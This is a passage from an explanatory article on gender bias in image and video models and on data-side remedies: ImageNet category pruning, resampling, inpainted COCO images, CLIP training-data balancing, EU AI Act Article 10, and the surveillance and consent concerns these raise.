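The two studies examined different stages of different generators, so both explanations can be right. A text encoder may associate "nurse" with women before the video model processes the prompt, and preference tuning may later change how often women appear. Neither study tested both stages in the same generator, so the relative importance of the two stages is unknown.

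One result from Cai and colleagues suggests that the text encoder isn't the only source of the bias. When CLIP scored pictures against prompts about "a person" doing one of the 42 activities, it slightly favoured women. If CLIP's associations alone determined the clips, most of the people in them should not have been men. The comparison is indirect, because it covers everyday activities rather than occupations and matches text with pictures rather than with other text.

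Training videos don't seem to explain the male majority either, at least in these models. Cai and colleagues examined WebVid-10M, the stock footage collection used to train ModelScope and VideoCrafter2. Men made up about 44% of the roughly 469,000 videos that matched the 42 verbs and had gender information, far below the 74% and 88% in the generated clips. They suspect the majority comes from the text-to-image models that these generators started from. That would fit what researchers have found in Stable Diffusion and LAION, but they didn't test it. The 44% also leaves out videos without gender information, which may have a different mix.

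All the generators in these two studies are open research models from 2023 and 2024, so anyone with a copy can repeat the tests, but the results may not apply to current commercial products. The companies behind those products haven't published their training videos, so outsiders can't make even the rough comparison that WebVid allows, such as comparing the share of lawyers who are women in the generated clips with the share in the training videos.

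## Attempts to correct the bias in the data

If a vision system learns a bias from its training images, changing those images should change the bias. Researchers have deleted categories, discarded or repeated images, edited the people in them, and removed selected image-text pairs from web-scale datasets. Retraining a model on the altered data also tests whether the original data caused its bias.

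### ImageNet's person categories

Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, cut the 2,832 categories of people in the full ImageNet to 158 in two steps. First, twelve graduate students flagged every label that was offensive or could offend when applied to the wrong person, such as "orphan". That removed 1,593 categories. Crowd workers then rated how easily each remaining word brings a picture to mind, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). "Skier" scored 4.5 and "job candidate" 2.64. Yang and colleagues recommended against training on the 1,081 categories that scored below 4.

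The second step addresses a source of stereotypes. A photograph rarely shows whether someone is Bahamian, but a search for "Bahamian" returns the most distinctive pictures, such as people in traditional costume. But the rating is a rough test. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, presumably because people can easily imagine one, yet nothing in a photograph distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman.

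Yang and colleagues next had crowd workers record perceived gender, skin colour and age in 100 images from each of 139 remaining categories. Women were under-represented overall. On average, 6.2% of a category's images showed someone with dark skin, compared with 66.4% for "rapper".

They decided against publishing these labels, because a wrong label could distress the person in the picture, and designed a web tool instead. A user would choose a category and a target mix, and the tool would drop images from the over-represented groups. It would also withhold a tenth of the smallest group's images, so that nobody could be sure which group a missing image belonged to. The tool could have balanced 131 categories by gender, 117 by skin colour and 81 by age, but only one attribute at a time, since balancing two would have left too few images. Without the labels, users couldn't check a model's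 error rates for each group.

Yang and colleagues didn't train a model on rebalanced images, so they didn't test how rebalancing affects a model. Their project page links to the paper and a blog post but not to the tool. ImageNet (2021) removed the categories from the full dataset but didn't change the 1,000-category benchmark, which has only three categories of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player). The revision therefore makes no difference to the many models trained on that benchmark.

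Few developers of other models seem to have adopted the new version either. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, checked 65 publicly available models pretrained on larger versions of ImageNet. Only one used the revised dataset, although 20 were newer than the revision. They also found 25,593 images from the old version that had stayed in the dataset under a different label. For example, some pictures once labelled "cover girl" are now labelled "G-string".

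### Resampling and its cost

Deleting categories does not change who appears in the remaining ones. The usual way to change that is to resample, either by discarding pictures of the over-represented group (undersampling) or by repeating pictures of the under-represented group (oversampling). The table shows an invented dataset of 600 pictures before and after undersampling.

| | Original pictures | After undersampling | Of these, with a child |
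|---|---|---|---|
| Women cooking | 80 | 40 | 20 |
| Men cooking | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Women not cooking | 120 | 120 | 30 |
| Men not cooking | 360 | 120 | 10 |

Undersampling leaves 320 pictures, with as many women as men among both the cooks and the others. Oversampling would reach the same balance with 880 pictures, but 280 of them would be copies that add no new people or kitchens.

The last column shows a problem that can remain after balancing. The children were not labelled, so they were not balanced. People are cooking in 43% of the pictures with a child (30 of 70) and in 20% of those without one (50 of 250), so a classifier can learn to treat a child as a sign of cooking. If it relied on this cue alone, it would label 31% of the women and 13% of the men as cooking, although 25% of each group cooks. Wang and colleagues suggested this mechanism to explain why their models' output still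 revealed gender after balancing.

An auditor could also label the children and balance them, but balancing each extra label means discarding more pictures. Some cues, such as the colour differences that Meister and colleagues found, also have no obvious label.

Wang and colleagues also tried milder versions of balancing on COCO by capping how much more often one gender could appear with any object. The results show how the loss of accuracy grows as balancing gets stricter. They measured accuracy by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is high when a model ranks pictures that contain an object above those that don't.

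| Largest allowed imbalance | Training pictures | Accuracy | Gender guessed correctly from the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 22,826 | 58.2 | 70.5% |
| 3 to 1 | 17,474 | 57.0 | 67.8% |
| 2 to 1 | 15,473 | 56.2 | 64.5% |
| Equal numbers | 6,156 | 48.2 | 63.2% |

Capping the ratio at 2 to 1 brought most of the improvement and lowered accuracy by two points. Going from there to equal numbers lowered accuracy by another eight points and made gender only slightly harder to guess. That loss probably comes mainly from discarding three fifths of the remaining pictures, so accuracy might fall less with a larger dataset. For a dataset like COCO, a moderate cap looks better than strict equality.

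### Repainting the people

A researcher can show the same scene once with a woman and once with a man, instead of choosing among existing pictures. Gender then can't be correlated with children, furniture or the colour of the grass, whether or not anyone labelled them. Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, did this for COCO with an inpainting model, which fills in a blanked-out part of a picture to match a text description. They blanked out the largest person in each image, and sometimes the second largest, and used the model to paint in a synthetic woman or man.

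Inpainting models can introduce new stereotypes, such as brighter clothes on women. Hirota and colleagues therefore generated 30 versions of each picture for each gender. They ranked the versions by how well each one matched the text, kept the original objects and kept the original colours, and used the one with the best combined rank.

They trained classifiers on the results and tested them on real photographs, using two measures of bias. For the first, they hid the people in the test photographs, had the model guess their gender, and divided the number of times it gave the more common answer by the number of times it gave the less common one. A ratio of 1 means the model guessed "man" and "woman" equally often. The second measure is the leakage from the model's output minus the leakage from the true labels. These are the results for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier.

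| Training data | Accuracy | Ratio with people hidden | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original COCO | 66.4 | 6.3 | 13.4 |
| Oversampled | 62.6 | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| Undersampled | 58.3 | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| Original and repainted pictures | 66.9 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Repainted pictures only | 66.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 |

Training only on repainted pictures nearly equalised the guesses and cut leakage by 44%, with almost no loss of accuracy. Two newer classifiers gave similar results. Adversarial training, which changes the model instead of the data, cut leakage further to 3.3 but lowered accuracy to 63.3.

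Mixing real and repainted pictures worked less well because a model can learn to associate traces of inpainting with women. COCO has more men than women, so when every real picture gains a counterpart of the other gender, most of the synthetic people are women. To check for this effect, Hirota and colleagues repainted one random body part, such as a hand, in each test picture. The ResNet-50 model trained on the mixture predicted 3.7 men for every woman in the untouched pictures but only 1.5 in the retouched ones. For the model trained only on repainted pictures, the ratio barely changed (1.9 and 1.8). Adding synthetic women to a dataset that has too few women can therefore create a new false cue.

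The method controls the scene better than it controls the person's appearance. Crowd workers compared 300 original images with their repainted versions. They rated held or nearby objects as similar 57% of the time and the objects' colours as similar 46% of the time, but chose the same skin tone for both versions only 29% of the time. Without the filters, all three figures were much lower. If the inpainting model gives women and men different clothes or handbags, those items are still linked to gender, which may explain some of the remaining leakage.

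Video would make this harder, because the synthetic person would have to look the same in every frame and movement would be another cue to control. The remedies for generated video described earlier avoid the problem by adjusting the prompt's embedding or the reward model instead of the training clips. New photographs of consenting people would contain no traces of inpainting, but FHIBE's cost shows how hard it would be to collect them at web scale.

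### Rebalancing CLIP's training data

For web-scale data, the cheapest option is to leave some of it out. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, did so at Google DeepMind and trained more than 150 CLIP models to measure the effect. Each model saw a billion image-text pairs from WebLI, Google's own web collection. Their method gives every pair a weight q between 0 and 1, the chance of keeping it. In simplified form, for pairs that show one person and a target of equal numbers, the weights have to satisfy two conditions:

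- representation: the average of q × (s − 0.5) is close to zero
- association: the average of q × (s − 0.5) × y is close to zero for every occupation.

Here s is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and y is 1 if the pair involves the occupation and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose ten pairs involve nurses, eight of whom are women. If every pair is kept, the terms for nurses add up to 8 × 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 3. Giving each pair with a female nurse a weight of 0.25 brings the sum to zero, which leaves two women and two men on average. The algorithm looks for weights that satisfy all the conditions together, and it could do this while keeping 90% of the data.

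Alabdulmohsin and colleagues also tried a stricter version that removed the link between gender and related things, such as computers and briefcases. They call these things proxies, because a model might associate pilots with men through cockpits and machinery even if the data showed equal numbers of female and male pilots.

In the test for representation bias, each trained model chose between "man" and "woman" for 8,000 ImageNet pictures, most of which show neither. A model that doesn't default to either word should favour the two equally on average. Balancing the data brought the models closer to equal, and including the proxies generally helped further. Training on a larger amount of unbalanced data made little difference.

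To measure association bias, they compared how strongly each model linked occupations to pictures of women and of men. Balancing reduced this bias too, but adding the proxies made the result worse. They think the algorithm can't fully satisfy so many conditions, so it gives up some of the balance between gender and occupation to meet the others.

The two biases also responded differently to fine-tuning. Some runs switched between original and balanced data partway through training. Representation bias depended mostly on the data used last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. Association bias changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last. A short round of fine-tuning can therefore correct a general lean towards "man", but not the link between nurses and women. This qualifies the more hopeful finding that fine-tuning can overwrite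 inherited bias. It suggests, too, that a company could bring back the lean towards "man" by fine-tuning a balanced model on its own skewed pictures.

Balancing made the models better at classifying images but worse at matching images with captions. The algorithm removes mainly images of people, so other subjects make up a larger share of the training data. The ImageNet classification benchmark mostly tests recognition of objects and animals, whereas people appear in more than 40% of the COCO images used for the matching test.

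That loss disappeared in a later comparison with SigLIP, a variant of CLIP with a different training objective. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues first removed poorly matched image-text pairs, then trained one model with balancing and one without. They showed each model a random picture of a man and one of a woman and had it choose which was, for example, the nurse. Their measure of bias is the largest gap, across occupations, between how often a model chose the man and how often it chose the woman.

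| | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| Largest gap, FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| Largest gap, UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| Largest gap, MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 77.0% | 77.5% |
| Correct COCO caption in the top five | 86.0% | 87.1% |

Accuracy didn't suffer, but 72% to 88% of the largest gap remained. On FairFace, the model chose one gender about 65% of the time, down from about 69%. The proxies may explain part of the shortfall, since this run included them and they had weakened the effect on association before. The algorithm also relies on automatic labels for gender and occupation, so it can't remove an imbalance that those labels miss. Even so, the result suggests that the counts of women and men in each occupation cause only part of the bias they predict. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues conclude that balancing helps but isn't enough to make downstream systems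 fair.

Google has since used the method in a family of models that anyone can download. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, report that the old SigLIP matched about 85.5% of random images more closely to "man" than to "woman", compared with about 57% for a new model of the same size. This large improvement can't be attributed to balancing alone, because the new version also had additional training objectives and text in many more languages. The published fairness results concentrate on representation and don't include the link between gender and occupation, which had been harder to reduce. Differences in accuracy between regions and income levels hardly changed.

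### What EU law requires of training data

Most of these remedies are voluntary, but the European Union's AI Act will require developers to address bias in high-risk systems, which include recruitment software and some uses of biometric identification. Under Article 10, developers must examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination or harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

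Article 10 doesn't set a numerical target, but it ties the data to the people and places the system is intended for. The natural baseline is therefore the population that will encounter the system, rather than an equal split or the makeup of the web. A hiring tool for one country would need data suited to that country's applicants. It's less clear how a small company could check this for a model that someone else pretrained on billions of web images. Most ordinary photo taggers and video generators fall outside the high-risk category, so Article 10 wouldn't cover them.

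These duties haven't started yet. The European Parliament announced in June that members had approved a set of simplifications (*AI Act*, 2026), and European Parliament Research now expects the law to take full effect in 2028 (*AI Act*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

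Checking for bias often requires knowing who belongs to which group, which can conflict with data protection law. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has an exception for high-risk systems. Developers may use sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data, keep it from other parties, record why they needed it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. EU law counts ethnicity, health and sexual orientation as sensitive, but not gender itself. The exception therefore matters most to audits that examine gender and ethnicity together, as *Gender Shades* did with gender and skin type.

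### The risk of exposing people to surveillance

Some remedies call for more pictures of people who are scarce in the data, which critics say can harm those people. Face recognition that works poorly on a group is less useful for tracking it, so if the police already watch that group more closely than others, better training data may mainly help them watch it more. The dataset itself is also a risk. If a company collects trans people's faces to stop a product from misgendering them, someone could also use the collection to train software to pick trans people out of a crowd. Beretta raised a similar worry about adding non-binary categories.

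Luccioni and Crawford object to the labelling as well as to its later uses. They argue that assigning an identity to someone from a photograph without consent takes away that person's right to self-determination, however carefully the annotators work. The revised ImageNet still contains identifiable children and people asleep on trains who didn't know they were being photographed, and better balance in the dataset would not help them.

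One reply is that leaving people out of the data doesn't protect them from surveillance. Companies and police forces have used face recognition despite its uneven error rates. A shopper whom a system wrongly identifies as a thief would have been better off with a more accurate one. This is a good argument when the system will be used anyway, but it is weaker when poor accuracy is the main obstacle to using it, because fixing the data could then expose many more people to it.

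The danger also varies with the task. A model that tags surfers or cooks doesn't need to recognise anyone. ImageNet's benchmark is available in a version with blurred faces, and the reported loss of accuracy from using it is marginal. Blurring makes the pictures far less useful for training face recognition, though anyone who knows a person's clothes or street may still be able to identify them.

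Obtaining consent addresses another part of the objection. Luccioni and Crawford point to Casual Conversations, a dataset whose participants agreed to take part, could describe their own age and gender, and were paid. FHIBE goes further by letting participants withdraw. But participants can consent only for themselves, and a system trained on a few thousand volunteers may later scan millions of people who resemble them but did not consent.

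Several remedies don't need new photographs of the underrepresented group. Undersampling discards pictures of the majority, and repainting replaces real people with synthetic ones, which removes the real faces from the training set. Both methods reduce the exposure of the people in the original pictures but don't eliminate it, because someone still has to label or outline them.
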